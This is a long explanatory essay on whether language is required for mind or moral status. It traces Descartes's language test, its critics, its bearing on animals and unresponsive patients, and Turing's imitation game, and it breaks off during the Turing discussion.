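# The Language Criterion for Minds and the Beings It Leaves Out

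## What is the language criterion, and what would it have to prove?

The language criterion is the view that a being has a mind, or moral status, only if it can use language. Its best-known early source is a 1637 passage by René Descartes on how to tell people from animals and talking machines, and philosophers have defended, revised and attacked it ever since. Taken strictly, the criterion rules out octopuses, newborn babies and adults who cannot communicate because of a brain injury. Whether these exclusions are right depends on which of several claims someone is making, and those claims require quite different proof.

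The injured adults are a useful first case because researchers can sometimes check whether an unresponsive patient is conscious. Neurologists diagnose a vegetative state when a patient fails to respond in any way to a long series of questions and requests. Ledford's *Brain scan allows unconscious patient to communicate* reports on a man with this diagnosis who answered yes-or-no questions through a brain scan. The researchers asked him to imagine playing tennis for yes and moving around a house for no, according to Scientific American's *Do Brain Scans of Comatose Patients Reveal a Conscious State?* In Ledford's article, Adrian Owen, one of the neuroscientists behind this work, calls the vegetative state "a diagnosis made on lack of evidence".

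Some researchers doubted that these scans detect awareness at all. In an earlier case of Owen's, a woman produced the expected brain activity on command. The psychologist Daniel Greenberg objected that the last word of the instruction might have triggered it without her being conscious. That explanation looks weaker for yes-or-no questions, since a question need not mention tennis or a house. Before the scan, though, the man's silence was equally consistent with his having a working mind and having none. What, if anything, does a being's silence show about whether it has a mind, and about how others ought to treat it?

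### Moral patients, moral agents and sentience

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Grounds of Moral Status* defines a being as having moral status if it matters morally, at least to some degree, for its own sake. Someone might refrain from kicking a dog because it belongs to a neighbour, or because, as Kant thought, people who are cruel to animals may become cruel to other people. Neither reason is about the dog's own sake, so neither is enough to give it moral status. If the dog's pain is itself a reason not to kick it, then the dog has moral status, and philosophers call it a moral patient.

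A moral agent can take right and wrong into account when it acts, and so can have duties and deserve blame. Most adults are both agents and patients, while a newborn is a patient but not yet an agent. Language is obviously connected with agency, since it is hard to see how a being could make a promise or answer an accusation without something like words. But few people accept that we owe nothing to a baby because it can't do these things. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes, people ordinarily think infants have the same full moral status as adults, and philosophers have had great trouble finding a theory that gives infants this status without also giving it to most animals.

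Sentience is the capacity to have experiences that feel good or bad, such as pleasure and pain. It is narrower than consciousness, which is the capacity to have any experience at all. McClelland (2026), in *How to Navigate Uncertainty About AI Consciousness*, illustrates the difference with the philosopher David Chalmers's example of "Vulcans", imaginary beings that are conscious but not sentient because none of their experiences is pleasant or unpleasant.

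### Enough for a mind, or required for one

Language is sufficient for mind if whatever uses language has a mind. It is necessary for mind if whatever lacks language lacks a mind. Neither claim implies the other. A bark from behind a door is enough to show that there is a dog in the house, but there can be a dog in the house without any barking.

The language criterion excludes beings without language only if it claims that language is necessary for a mind. Someone who holds just that speech is sufficient can credit every speaker with a mind and have no opinion about whether an octopus has one. So even a strong argument that conversation is excellent proof of a mind gives no reason to deny minds to beings that don't speak.

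The two claims also go wrong in different ways. A language test is any procedure that looks for a mind by checking whether a being can converse or use signs flexibly. A false positive, a being that passes the test but has no mind or cannot suffer, counts against sufficiency. A false negative, a being that fails the test but has a mind or can suffer, counts against necessity. In *Tests for consciousness in humans and beyond*, Bayne, Seth and colleagues treat the two kinds of error as separate dimensions of any test for consciousness, so a test can do well on one and badly on the other. They add that the rate of false positives can change with the population. For example, following a command may be very good evidence of consciousness in a human but poor evidence in some AI systems.

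*We Built a Mirror and Mistook It for a Mind* (2026) points out that the training material of current language models includes autobiography, fiction, diaries and psychotherapy, so they can talk convincingly about inner life whether or not they have one. *No Reliable Evidence of Self-Reported Sentience in Small Large Language Models* (2026) found that several small models do not report being sentient, and measurements of their internal activity gave no sign that these answers were untruthful. If the answers are true, a system can converse fluently without being sentient.

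False negatives are easier to count, at least among patients. Bodien, Allanson and colleagues (2024), in *Cognitive Motor Dissociation in Disorders of Consciousness*, studied 353 adults with disorders of consciousness at six centres. Of the 241 who showed no observable response to spoken commands, 60 (25%) responded to commands on functional MRI, which tracks blood flow in the brain, or on EEG, which records its electrical activity. About half of the 60 had already shown some other sign of awareness at the bedside, such as following something with their eyes, so the result doesn't show that a quarter of apparently unconscious patients were aware. Still, many people who fail the ordinary test are doing something that takes a mind.

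The scanner test also depends on language. To pass, a patient has to understand a spoken instruction and keep acting on it for minutes. A patient who felt pain but no longer understood speech would fail both the bedside test and the scanner test.

### A sign of thought, or a part of it

Sankey (2010), in *Descartes's Language Test and Ape Language Research*, distinguishes two reasons for thinking that beings without language have no minds. The evidential claim is that language is a sign by which others can know that a mind is present. The constitutive claim is that there can be no thought without language. Sankey reads Descartes as making only the evidential claim. On this reading, animals' lack of language leaves people without positive evidence that animals have minds, but it can't conclusively establish that they have none.

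Sankey uses apes to show the difference between the evidential and constitutive claims. Washoe was a chimpanzee whose trainers reported that she reliably used 132 signs of American Sign Language by the age of five. Researchers have argued ever since about whether such signing amounts to language. If it does, then on the evidential claim Washoe may have been thinking all along, and learning to sign only allowed her to show it. On the constitutive claim, she had no mind before the lessons and acquired one by learning to sign.

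Sankey finds that implausible, because animals that use no signs rear their young, find food and avoid predators in ways that seem to involve a mind. Defenders of the constitutive claim reply that people specify a belief by giving a sentence that expresses it, which suggests that a belief has no identity apart from its linguistic form. Even if that argument succeeds, it concerns beliefs and would need further support to apply to pain.

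An intermediate position is that language is not part of what thinking is, but every thinker does in fact have it. This still makes language necessary for thought, so it also excludes beings without language. Defending it requires a survey of thinkers, rather than the philosophical argument that the constitutive claim requires.

### From no language to no moral claim

To get from silence to moral exclusion, the criterion usually needs a chain of three steps:

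- no language, so no thought;
- no thought, so no feeling;
- no feeling, so no moral claim.

The chain is valid, so if every step holds without exception, a being that cannot use language has no moral claim on anyone. But each step is a universal statement that a single counterexample would refute, and each needs its own argument. This is easier to see with the chain reversed: whatever has a moral claim can feel, whatever can feel can think, and whatever can think has language. Someone could accept any one of these and reject the other two.

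Inferring that a being without language does not think requires language to be necessary for thought. The evidential claim supports only the weaker conclusion that observers have no evidence of thought in such a being. The rest of the argument needs the premise that the being does not think, and observers' lack of evidence does not establish that.

The step from no thought to no feeling is, I would have said at first glance, the least plausible of the three,

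 and it has few defenders even among people who deny thought to animals. Sankey describes a traditional picture on which animals perhaps feel pain but do not think, hope or reason, and whoever holds that picture has already given this step up. A defender could argue that nothing hurts unless the sufferer also believes something, for instance that it is injured. Or a defender could make the step true by definition, by counting every feeling as a kind of thought. That only moves the difficulty, because "no language, so no thought" would then have to show that silent animals feel nothing, and not merely that they have no beliefs. The word "thought" has to mean the same thing in both steps.

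Evidence from octopuses challenges this part of the chain. Crook (2021), in *Behavioral and neurophysiological evidence suggests affective pain experience in octopus*, starts from the idea that pain is unpleasant and relief from it rewarding, so an animal in pain may learn to avoid the place where it hurt and to prefer a place where relief came. This reasoning does not require the animal to have language. If octopuses do feel pain, as this evidence suggests, then either they think without language or they feel without thinking, and one of the steps in the chain is false. The evidence is not conclusive. Sinmez, van den Hoven and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and Metazoan Nervous Systems*, caution that avoidance can also come from fear, learning or reflexes, and that similar behaviour does not by itself establish similar experience.

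Sentientism, the view that a being is a moral patient if and only if it is sentient, implies that a being without feelings has no moral claim. McClelland adopts sentientism but grants that it is controversial. Howells-Whitaker and Lazar argue in *Artificial Persons* (2026) that a being with no feelings could still be a person if it had a sense of justice and a conception of the good. This dispute matters less for the octopus, because the doubt there is whether it feels.

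A philosopher could also tie moral status directly to language, without arguing that thought or feeling depends on it. The philosopher would then have to explain why pain should not matter morally when the being in pain has no language.

### How much silence is worth

According to the evidential claim, silence is evidence that may be strong or weak. A small calculation with illustrative numbers shows what the strength of that evidence depends on.

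How strongly silence counts against a being's having a mind depends on how many beings with minds speak. In a hypothetical group of 200 beings, 100 have minds and 100 don't, so a being picked at random has a 50% chance of having a mind. The mindless beings never speak. If 99% of the beings with minds speak, only one of them is silent, along with the 100 mindless beings. A silent being then has a 1 in 101 chance of having a mind, or about 1%. If only 5% of the beings with minds speak, 95 of them are silent along with the same 100, and the chance is 95 in 195, or about 49%.

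More generally, if *s* is the share of minded beings that speak, the probability that a silent being has a mind is (1 − *s*)/(2 − *s*), given the same even start and the same assumption about mindless things. When *s* is 1, the probability is zero, which is what strict necessity means. When *s* is 0, as with newborn babies, it stays at 50%. None of them talk, so a newborn's silence carries no information about whether it has a mind. Sankey's description of silence as a mere lack of positive evidence is about right for babies but too weak for healthy adults, since nearly all of them would answer a question they heard. Speech proves a mind in both versions of the example, even where only 5% of minds speak and silence shows almost nothing.

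The brain-scan research gives a real figure for such a share. In the study by Bodien and colleagues, 112 patients visibly followed commands, but only 43 of them, or 38%, also responded on the scan or EEG. Suppose the same share held for aware patients who cannot move, and the test never gave a false positive. A patient with a 50% chance of being aware before the test would then still have about a 38% chance after a blank result (the match between the two figures is a coincidence). The true share among patients who cannot move could well differ, because nobody has an independent way to identify which of them are aware.

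The assumption that mindless things never speak can also fail, which makes both speech and silence weaker evidence. If 5% of minded beings and 5% of mindless ones speak, the probability that a being has a mind stays at 50% whether or not it speaks. Gorenshtein, Adiniaev and colleagues (2026), in *False-Positive Calls of Reimplemented Published Analyses for Covert Command-Following*, found a similar problem in tests for hidden awareness. They ran ten published EEG analyses on recordings from patients who had received no study command, so any "response" to a command was false. Three of the analyses gave positive results for between 14% and 23% of patients, and the other seven for about 7% or fewer. The analyses were rebuilt, mostly from published descriptions, so the originals may behave differently. Bodien's team also chose its statistics to keep false positives down. Still, the 25% figure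 would be firmer if every contributing centre's method had passed the same check.

In most disputed cases, the hard part is estimating what share of minds speak. We have plenty of data on human adults, but for octopuses, or for minds of some unfamiliar kind, someone would have to assemble a fair sample of minds and count how many speak. That requires a way to find the silent ones without a language test. Anyone who accepts only language as evidence of mind will conclude that every known mind speaks, because their sample excludes any mind that doesn't.

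## Why did Descartes take speech as the only sure sign of thought?

Descartes's view of speech grew out of his physiology. In the *Treatise on Man*, which he never published, he imagined that God had made a human body out of earth, with nerves and muscles but no soul. He argued that this body would still digest food and walk, and that it would grimace and cry if something burned its hand. Part V of his *Discourse on the Method* (1637) summarises the idea, and Newman (2001), in *Unmasking Descartes's Case for the Bete Machine Doctrine*, treats it as the groundwork for what Descartes went on to claim about animals. If a body without a soul can do all this, then walking, eating and wincing don't prove that somebody has a mind, so Descartes needed to find some other behaviour that did.

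Descartes was also answering the essayist Michel de Montaigne, who had argued in the previous century that similar results come from similar faculties, so an animal that acts cleverly must reason much as people do. According to *Descartes on Animals* (1992), Descartes believed that Montaigne and his follower Pierre Charron threatened the idea that people and animals differ in kind. A test that every human being but no animal could pass would restore that distinction.

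### The talking machine and the clock

In Part V Descartes supposes that there are machines built to look like people and imitate them as closely as possible, and he offers two ways of telling them from real people. The University of Pittsburgh's *Descartes's two tests for mind (and especially for animal mind)* sets out the passages on both ways and calls them the language test and the action test.

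Descartes grants that an engineer could make a machine that utters words, even words that fit what people do to its body. It might ask what you want when touched in one place and cry out that you are hurting it when touched in another. But he could not conceive of a machine that arranged its words in enough different ways "to respond to the meaning of all that might be said in its presence", which he says even the dullest people can do. The cry of pain doesn't prove thought, because a spring behind the right spot would explain it. By this standard, cries and flinches would not show that a being thinks, even if they were the only evidence it could offer.

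The action test applies the same idea to everything else people do. Descartes accepted that machines might do some things as well as we do, or better, but thought they would fail at others. He called reason "a universal instrument" that serves in every situation, whereas a bodily organ needs a particular arrangement for each action. He thought it "morally impossible" for one machine to contain enough arrangements to cope with all of life. In the language of the time, this meant impossible for all practical purposes, not logically contradictory.

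A calculation with made-up numbers illustrates the difficulty. With a vocabulary of 1,000 words, there are 10³⁰ possible ten-word strings. Even if only one in 10¹⁸ made sense, a trillion sensible remarks would be left, and a machine with a separate mechanism for each reply would need a trillion mechanisms. But a machine that computes its answers from general rules doesn't need a separate mechanism for each one. Language models, which now hold long conversations on almost any subject, don't look up their replies in a list. Alan Turing kept Descartes's demand for open-ended conversation but dropped the assumption that no machine could meet it.

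Newman argues that Descartes did not make a prediction that has since failed. On this reading, Descartes denied that a machine could use words *in order to* declare its thoughts, since it has none, but he never denied that a sufficiently elaborate machine could convincingly appear to do so. He said himself that a machine made by God might show more artistry than he could imagine. A being that fails the tests is therefore a machine, but one that passes may be either a machine or a being with a mind.

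Newman uses an experiment on the wasp *Sphex* to show how behaviour that seems intelligent can turn out not to involve reason. The wasp paralyses a cricket, drags it to the mouth of her burrow, goes in to inspect, then comes out and pulls the cricket inside. This looks like forethought, but if someone moves the cricket a few inches during the inspection, she drags it back to the entrance and inspects again. On one occasion she did so forty times. A creature using reason would presumably have adapted.

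Newman's reading fits the *Discourse* better than the letters. Descartes later called speech "the only certain sign of thought hidden in a body", and a certain sign should be enough to show that thought is present. If he meant that strictly, present-day machines are a serious problem for his view.

The action test also has a weakness. Descartes noticed that many animals outdo people at one task and show no skill at others. If their skill came from a mind, he argued, they would have more mind than we do and would be better at everything. He compared them to a clock, which doesn't understand time but measures it more exactly than any person can. This argument works only if every mind is general-purpose. A creature could think well about finding its way home and about nothing else, and its abilities would then look as uneven as the clock's.

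### Which signs count

Descartes tightened the language test in a letter of 23 November 1646 to an English nobleman, William Cavendish, Marquess of Newcastle. Jonathan Bennett's translation is in the *Selected Correspondence of Descartes* (2013). The only outward actions that show a thinking soul, Descartes told Newcastle, are

- spoken words or other signs
- that bear on whatever subject comes up
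- and do not express a passion.

Descartes wrote "or other signs" for the sake of deaf people. In a passage of the *Discourse* reproduced in Appalachian State University's *Descartes on the significance of language*, he observes that people born deaf usually invent signs to make themselves understood. Magpies and parrots, by contrast, can pronounce words but do not show that they think what they are saying. The comparison counters the view that animals merely lack the organs of speech. It also means that Descartes counted deaf signers as thinkers, though some who later applied the criterion were unwilling to.

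Descartes required only that speech be relevant to some topic. Parrots fail this test because their words have nothing to do with the subject at hand. People who are insane pass it, because their talk keeps to some topic even when it "doesn't follow reason". Descartes deliberately set the standard low so that every human being would meet it, however badly they reasoned.

The condition about passions matters most. Descartes used the word for states such as fear, hunger and joy, which come over a creature whether or not it thinks. If a magpie has learned to greet its mistress because she always gives it a titbit when it does, the greeting expresses only its hope of eating. He explained the tricks of dogs, horses and monkeys in the same way, as expressions of fear, hope or joy that need no thought.

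Henry More, a Cambridge philosopher who exchanged letters with Descartes in 1648 and 1649, attacked this condition. Cohen (1936), in *Descartes and Henry More on the Beast-Machine*, translated the parts of their letters that concern animals. More wrote that dogs nod yes with their tails and beg at table with little barks, and that a dog sometimes touches its master's elbow with a paw to remind him that he has forgotten it. Descartes replied that these motions accompany the passions and must be distinguished from language.

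Descartes could not dismiss every sign that serves a want as merely the expression of a passion, because a good deal of human talk, such as asking for bread at dinner, would then fail the test too. The relevant difference must be that people can also talk about bread when they are not hungry. An observer could look for this ability in animals, and Descartes claimed that nobody had ever seen it.

More also asked about babies, who do not speak for months. Descartes believed that they have rational souls. He answered that he judged infants to have minds only because he saw that they have the same nature as adults, whereas animals never develop far enough to show a sure sign of thought. So in his view, a being that does not speak can still count as having a mind if it belongs to a kind whose adults speak. Cottingham (1978), in *A Brute to the Brutes?*, accordingly restates the argument as the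 claim that whatever neither speaks nor can acquire language does not think.

This allows Descartes to credit infants with minds, but on a different sort of evidence, their resemblance to beings he already knows to have minds. Montaigne's followers wanted to argue similarly for dogs, from their eyes, ears and behaviour. Descartes could answer that adult dogs don't talk either, but that leaves him with no clear verdict on an unfamiliar kind of creature that nobody has watched grow up.

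### "They would express their thoughts also"

In the letter to Newcastle, Descartes considers whether animals talk among themselves and we fail to understand them. He rejects this, arguing that dogs and some other animals express their passions to us and "would express their thoughts also if they had any".

Descartes needs this premise to treat an animal's silence as evidence that it does not think, rather than as a lack of evidence. In the terms of the previous section's calculation, he is claiming that nearly every thinker able to show its passions would also speak. If he is right, silence is strong evidence against having a mind.

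Descartes's premise, that a creature able to show its passions would also show its thoughts if it had any, is plausible for human beings. Someone who can show that she is hungry and frightened, and who also has opinions, will usually find a way to express them in time, as deaf people do when they invent signs. The premise is doubtful for a dog, because its ways of showing passions may not serve to show thoughts. A whine reveals distress because distress produces whining, and anyone who has lived with a dog soon connects the two. A whine has no such connection to the belief that there is a bone behind the shed. To convey that belief, the dog would need some way of picking out the bone and the shed, and it could have the belief without having any signs for them.

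Infants are a counterexample to Descartes's premise that thinkers express their thoughts. A three-month-old baby makes its hunger and anger clear but expresses no thoughts, even though on his view it has a mind. He could reply that this is temporary. The premise then becomes that thinkers express their thoughts sooner or later, and all the evidence for that comes from one species, humans.

Descartes also noted in the *Discourse* that people born deaf make themselves understood to those who are regularly with them and have time to learn their language. Expressing a thought requires an audience willing to make an effort to understand it. Descartes concluded that animals had no thoughts to express, but he did not report that anyone had first made that effort with an animal.

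Newman defends the premise better by tying it to the idea of reason as a universal instrument. A creature with reason can turn its means to new purposes, so if a dog's signals came from reason, the dog should sometimes use them to convey something other than a present passion. Nobody observes this, so the signals don't come from reason.

This argument is much stronger than the bare assertion in the letter, but it establishes less. It shows at most that the dog does not signal by reasoning. The dog could still have thoughts, because a creature might reason about food or danger and still signal by instinct. Newman prefers the weaker conclusion as an account of what such tests show. Descartes claimed more when he wrote to Newcastle, calling the use of signs very strong evidence that animals do not speak because "they have no thoughts".

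### What he conceded to Henry More

More wrote his first letter to Descartes on 11 December 1648, after his friends Samuel Hartlib and Ralph Cudworth persuaded him to, according to the University of Cambridge. He admired Descartes enormously but loathed this one doctrine. Descartes's reply of 5 February 1649 contains his most careful statement of it.

Descartes regarded it as established that nobody can prove that animals think. But he added, "I don't think we can prove that there isn't" any thought in them, since the human mind does not reach into their hearts. This was a retreat from his earlier replies to critics of the *Meditations*, where, as Cohen points out, he had claimed to have a very rigorous proof that animals lack thought, one that nobody had refuted.

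What remained was a question of probability, and Descartes set out the considerations on each side. He could find only one argument in the animals' favour. They have eyes, ears and tongues like ours, so they probably have sensation like ours, and since our sensation includes thought, theirs may as well. Against this he put several arguments:

- It is more probable that worms, flies and caterpillars move like machines than that they all have immortal souls.
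- Bodies can move without the mind's help, as they do in convulsions.
- People can build automata that move without thought, so nature should be able to build much better ones.
- No animal has ever used real speech, which he called the main reason.

The argument about worms and flies depends on Descartes's own theory that whatever thinks has an immortal soul. Without that theory, there is no reason to assume that a dog thinks only if a fly does too. He had argued similarly to Newcastle that there was no reason to credit some animals with thought and not all of them, and that oysters and sponges are too imperfect for this to be credible. But a dog has a great deal that a sponge lacks. Convulsions and automata show that animals *could* be machines, not that they are. The remaining evidence is speech, which is a certain sign of thought only when it is present. When it is absent, Descartes needs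 the premise that thinkers would express their thoughts, and he has conceded that he can't check it from the inside.

The letter therefore supports Sankey's view that Descartes was making only the evidential claim. He argued that if animals had thoughts, people would probably have heard about it by now, but he never argued that thought without words is impossible.

### Did he deny that animals feel?

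Near the end of the same letter, Descartes adds that he is speaking of thought and not of life or sensation. He says he does not deny that animals have sensation, "in so far as that depends on a part of the body". Philosophers have argued about this qualification ever since, because if Descartes denied only thought to animals, his criterion cannot show whether they suffer.

Cottingham tried to settle the matter by separating seven claims that people run together under the label "animal machine":

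1. Animals are machines.
2. They are automata.
3. They lack thought.
4. They lack language.
5. They are not conscious of themselves.
6. They are not conscious at all.
7. They feel nothing whatever.

Cottingham argues that Descartes held the first five theses, was unclear about the sixth, and did not hold the seventh, the "monstrous thesis" that animals feel nothing. Calling animals machines does not commit anyone to this view, since Descartes thought the human body was a machine in the same sense. "Automaton" probably meant only a thing that moves itself, and Leibniz called the human soul a spiritual automaton without implying that people feel nothing.

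The claim that animals do not think is harder to deal with, because Descartes sometimes stretched "thought" to cover seeing and hearing. Cottingham replies that Descartes counted seeing as a thought only insofar as the mind is aware that it sees. An animal could then see, or be in pain, without the reflective awareness that would make its state a thought. Cottingham finds support for this in the language argument itself. "He does not speak, therefore he does not think" has some force if thinking is fairly demanding. If thinking included every feeling, the argument would become "he does not speak, therefore he does not feel", and Cottingham finds it inconceivable that Descartes would have offered that to his correspondents as obviously decisive.

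He also argues that a man who believed that animals feel nothing would hardly write, as Descartes did, of a dog's fear, hope and joy, or of the anger and hunger that animals communicate to us. This evidence is weaker than it looks, because it depends partly on translation. Cottingham's English version has the magpie's greeting express "one of its feelings", but the French has "passions", and as Newman notes, Descartes could use that word in a general sense for whatever happens in a body mechanically. In that sense a dog could have a passion of fear without feeling afraid.

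Cottingham grants that the greatest difficulty comes from Descartes's dualism. Descartes divided the created world into minds, or thinking substance, and matter, or extended substance. An animal has no mind, so it must be entirely matter, and its hunger can only be contractions that lead certain limbs to move. A consistent Cartesian would say no more about the animal's hunger, but Cottingham answers that Descartes was not consistent. Descartes had trouble explaining even human pain, which he attributed to a mysterious intermingling of mind and body, so it is not surprising that he never settled the question of animal pain.

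Cohen quotes a letter that is evidence against this charitable reading, and Cottingham's article does not discuss it. On 11 June 1640, Descartes wrote to his friend Marin Mersenne that pain exists only in the understanding, and that animals have the outward movements that accompany pain in us but not pain properly speaking. Cohen concludes that the sensation Descartes allowed animals was purely bodily and unconscious. Given this letter, it seems more likely than not that Descartes did deny that animals suffer, at least in 1640.

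Even so, Cottingham is right about the argument from speech. If Newman has reconstructed the case correctly, the two tests are only one step in Descartes's argument that animals do not feel. He held that mechanical causes explain what animals do when they are not apparently reasoning, and he used the tests to show that their apparently reasoned behaviour is mechanical too. An animal soul would then explain nothing, so there was no reason to assume one, and he thought that only a soul can feel. Somebody who accepts the language test but thinks that brains produce pain has no reason to conclude with Descartes that animals feel nothing.

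Descartes told Henry More that his view was less hard on animals than kind to people, because it clears people of any suspicion of crime when they eat or kill animals. That would follow most easily if animals feel nothing. But he was thinking of the followers of Pythagoras, who believed that souls pass between human and animal bodies, so the crime he meant may have been closer to murder than to cruelty. He did not discuss whether an animal's pain might matter even if the animal cannot think, a question Jeremy Bentham took up in 1789.

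### The doctrine without the doubts

Later Cartesians mostly dropped Descartes's hesitation. According to *The use of scripture in the beast machine controversy*, those who adopted the theory typically followed him in denying animals any mental activity. Cohen cites writers of the period who treated belief in the beast-machine as the test of a true Cartesian.

The priest and philosopher Nicolas Malebranche stated the doctrine most bluntly. In *The Search after Truth*, which he began to publish in 1674, he wrote that animals eat without pleasure, cry without pain, fear nothing and know nothing. He argued that animals cannot suffer because suffering is a punishment for sin, animals have not sinned, and a just God would not let the innocent suffer. Cohen lists this among the stock arguments for the beast-machine. In a well-known story, Malebranche kicks a pregnant dog and assures a shocked visitor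 that it feels nothing. Cohen traces the charge of inhumanity to a memoir in a 1759 edition, more than forty years after Malebranche died, so it is poor evidence of how he behaved.

The argument from justice has no premise about language. If it works, it shows that even a talking animal feels no pain, provided the animal has not sinned. By this stage the claim that animals feel no pain rested far more on theology than on their lack of speech.

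### Four early replies

In his main reply, More suggested that Descartes had been driven to treat animals as machines by the belief that whatever thinks is immortal. On that belief, animals either are insensible machines or have immortal souls, and More asked why Descartes had not chosen souls, as Pythagoras and Plato had. He also argued that a parrot could not imitate our voices unless it heard them, and that it surely knows it wants the food it gets by talking. A dog that has stolen a morsel, he said, slinks away with its head down, as if conscious of what it has done.

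Descartes could explain the dog's posture as an effect of past beatings, and More never refuted that. But More mostly defended animals' sense and memory, and he was willing to give up their reason. Cohen found that More argued in a later book, *The Immortality of the Soul*, that if animals had free and reflexive reason, some of them would be able to speak. So More accepted language as a test of reason but refused to treat it as a test of feeling. That distinction gives a critic most of what they need to reject the inference from no thought to no feeling.

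The French Jesuit Guillaume-Hyacinthe Bougeant disagreed with Descartes and claimed that animals do speak. He suggested that their souls are fallen angels awaiting the Last Judgement, which would explain how animals can think without contradicting the theology of heaven. His book was partly a joke, but the authorities took it seriously. The title page of the 1739 English edition, *A philosophical amusement upon the language of beasts*, describes him as "now confined at La Fleche on account of this work". The Max Planck Institute for the History of Science describes a complaint to the Inquisition in New Spain against someone who owned a Spanish translation.

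Bougeant's joke rested on the argument that animals that live and work together, as beavers do, could hardly coordinate without some way of making themselves understood to one another. But he held that they speak only about their needs and passions, which is what Descartes had said of their signals. The two men agreed about what animals do and disagreed about whether to call it language. Bougeant does show how much Descartes built into his definition of speech by excluding passions from it, but he gives no example of an animal that talks about anything besides its needs and passions.

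In *Man a Machine* (1747), the French physician La Mettrie proposed trying to teach an ape a language. The Swiss doctor Johann Conrad Amman had taught deaf pupils to speak by having them watch and feel the movements of the mouth and throat. La Mettrie thought that a young ape, carefully chosen for its intelligence and taught by someone as good as Amman, might well learn a language too. He added that before humans had words, they were one animal species among others.

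Perhaps, then, apes don't speak because nobody has taught them, just as a deaf child might not have spoken before Amman arrived. If so, we could infer something about an ape's education from its silence, but very little about its mind. More than two centuries passed before anyone raised a chimpanzee, such as Washoe, with sign language. La Mettrie did not object to the language test, and he expected the ape to pass it. His argument doesn't help an animal that could never learn language, however good the teacher. He also turned Descartes's physiology against him, arguing that if a body can do everything an animal does, it might do everything a person does, and then speech is no sign of an immaterial soul either. Cohen notes that La Mettrie claimed intellectual descent from Descartes.

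David Hume challenged the action test in a section of *A Treatise of Human Nature* (1739) on the reason of animals. He argued, much as Montaigne had, that when animals act as we do, we should suppose that the causes are alike too. He set aside remarkable instincts such as nest-building and concentrated on ordinary learning. A dog that has been burned avoids the fire, and it expects a beating when it hears a certain tone in its master's voice. The dog has experienced one thing following another and now expects the second when it meets the first.

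A Cartesian will say that this is only habit, and Hume agrees. But he thinks most human reasoning about matters of fact is the same kind of habit. People associate heat with fire because they are used to finding them together, not because they perceive a necessary connection between them. He therefore proposes that a theory of mind is probably false if it explains ordinary human thinking by something too subtle for animals, children or uneducated people. Descartes had argued from the clumsiness of animals that they lack reason. Hume replies that reason is simpler than Descartes supposed, and that animals have a good deal of it.

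Hume shows that a dog can draw conclusions from experience, a kind of learning that needs no words. But his argument does not address speech, and it does not show that a dog can consider something it has never encountered or answer a question about it. Descartes took the ability to answer whatever is said as the evidence for a mind that can do these things.

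## Does the Turing test exclude minds that cannot converse?

In 1950 the British mathematician Alan Turing proposed that a machine should count as thinking if people who questioned it in writing could not tell it from a person. This resembles Descartes's language test, except that Turing expected machines to pass. Descartes also treated an animal's silence as evidence that it had no thoughts, whereas Turing claimed only that a good enough conversationalist thinks. He drew no conclusion about beings that cannot converse, but many people have since used his test as if failing it showed that a being does not think.

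### How the game works

Turing's article, "Computing Machinery and Intelligence", starts with a party game for a man, a woman and an interrogator in another room. The interrogator sends written questions to both players and tries to work out which is which, while the man does his best to mislead. Turing then asked what would happen if a machine took the man's part. Some readers think the interrogator should still be looking for a woman, but Abramson (2011), in *Descartes' influence on Turing*, finds ample evidence against this, and almost everyone now treats the game as a choice between a person and a machine. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Turing Test* sets it out roughly as follows:

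1. The interrogator sits apart from a person and a machine, and knows them only as X and Y.
2. The interrogator puts questions to either of them, for example whether X plays chess, and X has to answer.
3. The machine tries to pass for the person, and the person tries to help the interrogator.
4. The interrogator says which of the two is the person.

Abramson counts a machine as passing if interrogators do no better than chance at telling it from the person. Turing's forecast was less demanding. He predicted that in about fifty years an average interrogator would have no more than a 70% chance of choosing correctly after five minutes of questioning, so the machine would need to fool the interrogator in only three games out of ten. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy treats the time limit and the percentage as adjustable, so the test could be good even if the forecast was wrong.

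Turing kept the players out of sight so that a machine's looks would not count against it. But a nonverbal being such as a dog cannot answer written questions, and the same arrangement hides any other evidence it could offer of having a mind.

### The pencil line in Jefferson's lecture

The philosopher Daniel Dennett suggested in 1985 that Descartes might have inspired the game, but he was guessing. Abramson found physical evidence. Turing's article quotes "The Mind of Mechanical Man", a lecture the neurosurgeon Geoffrey Jefferson delivered in London on 9 June 1949. King's College, Cambridge, holds Turing's own copy, and the catalogue attributes the markings in it to him. One coloured line runs beside the passage Turing quoted. Abramson found another beside Jefferson's summary of Descartes's two tests, drawn so heavily that the dent carries through five pages.

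Turing therefore very likely knew of Descartes's test when he wrote his article. Abramson allows that he may have got the idea from it, or may have marked the passage because it matched a plan he already had. A report Turing wrote in 1948 already describes a small version of the game, in which a chess player tries to tell whether a weak human player or a set of written rules is choosing the opposing moves. This suggests that Jefferson's summary more likely sharpened the idea than supplied it.

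Jefferson rejected Descartes's separate soul but kept his language test. He thought no computer would pass it, because the nervous system was far more complex than physicists realised. So the version of the test that Turing encountered did not depend on an immortal soul, and his remaining disagreement with Jefferson was about what machines would be able to do.

### Passing is enough

Turing raised an objection to his own proposal. A machine might do something that deserves to be called thinking but is "very different from what a man does", and it would then lose the imitation game. He called this objection "a very strong one" but answered that it need not trouble us if somebody can build a machine that plays the game well.

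Turing wanted to know whether machines can think, and a single thinking machine would settle that, however many others his game missed. In the same way, a leaky sieve can show that a river contains gold, since one nugget is enough, but an empty sieve doesn't show that a particular bucket of gravel contains none. Failing the game likewise doesn't show that a particular octopus or patient lacks a mind, and Turing did not offer it for that purpose.

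Turing held that a being thinks if it passes the test, but may or may not think if it fails. This is nearly the reverse of the view that Newman finds in Descartes, for whom only failure was conclusive.

According to Abramson, Turing did set one requirement for thought in computers, and it does not involve conversation. The computer's behaviour must be unpredictable even to someone who has access to its program. Abramson infers this from Turing's replies to an objection by Ada Lovelace, who wrote about Charles Babbage's planned computing engine in the 1840s and held that a machine can do only what we tell it to do. Turing thought it would be "a gross form of cheating" to arrange a machine's experiences so that it grew into a form its makers had planned in advance. He expected any machine that passed the test to meet the unpredictability requirement too. An octopus would presumably meet it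 if it were extended to animals.

### How the test becomes a requirement

Turing's wording encouraged people to misread him. He called the question whether machines can think "too meaningless" to deserve discussion and proposed replacing it with a question about the imitation game. If the game fully replaces the question, then a machine that loses does not think.

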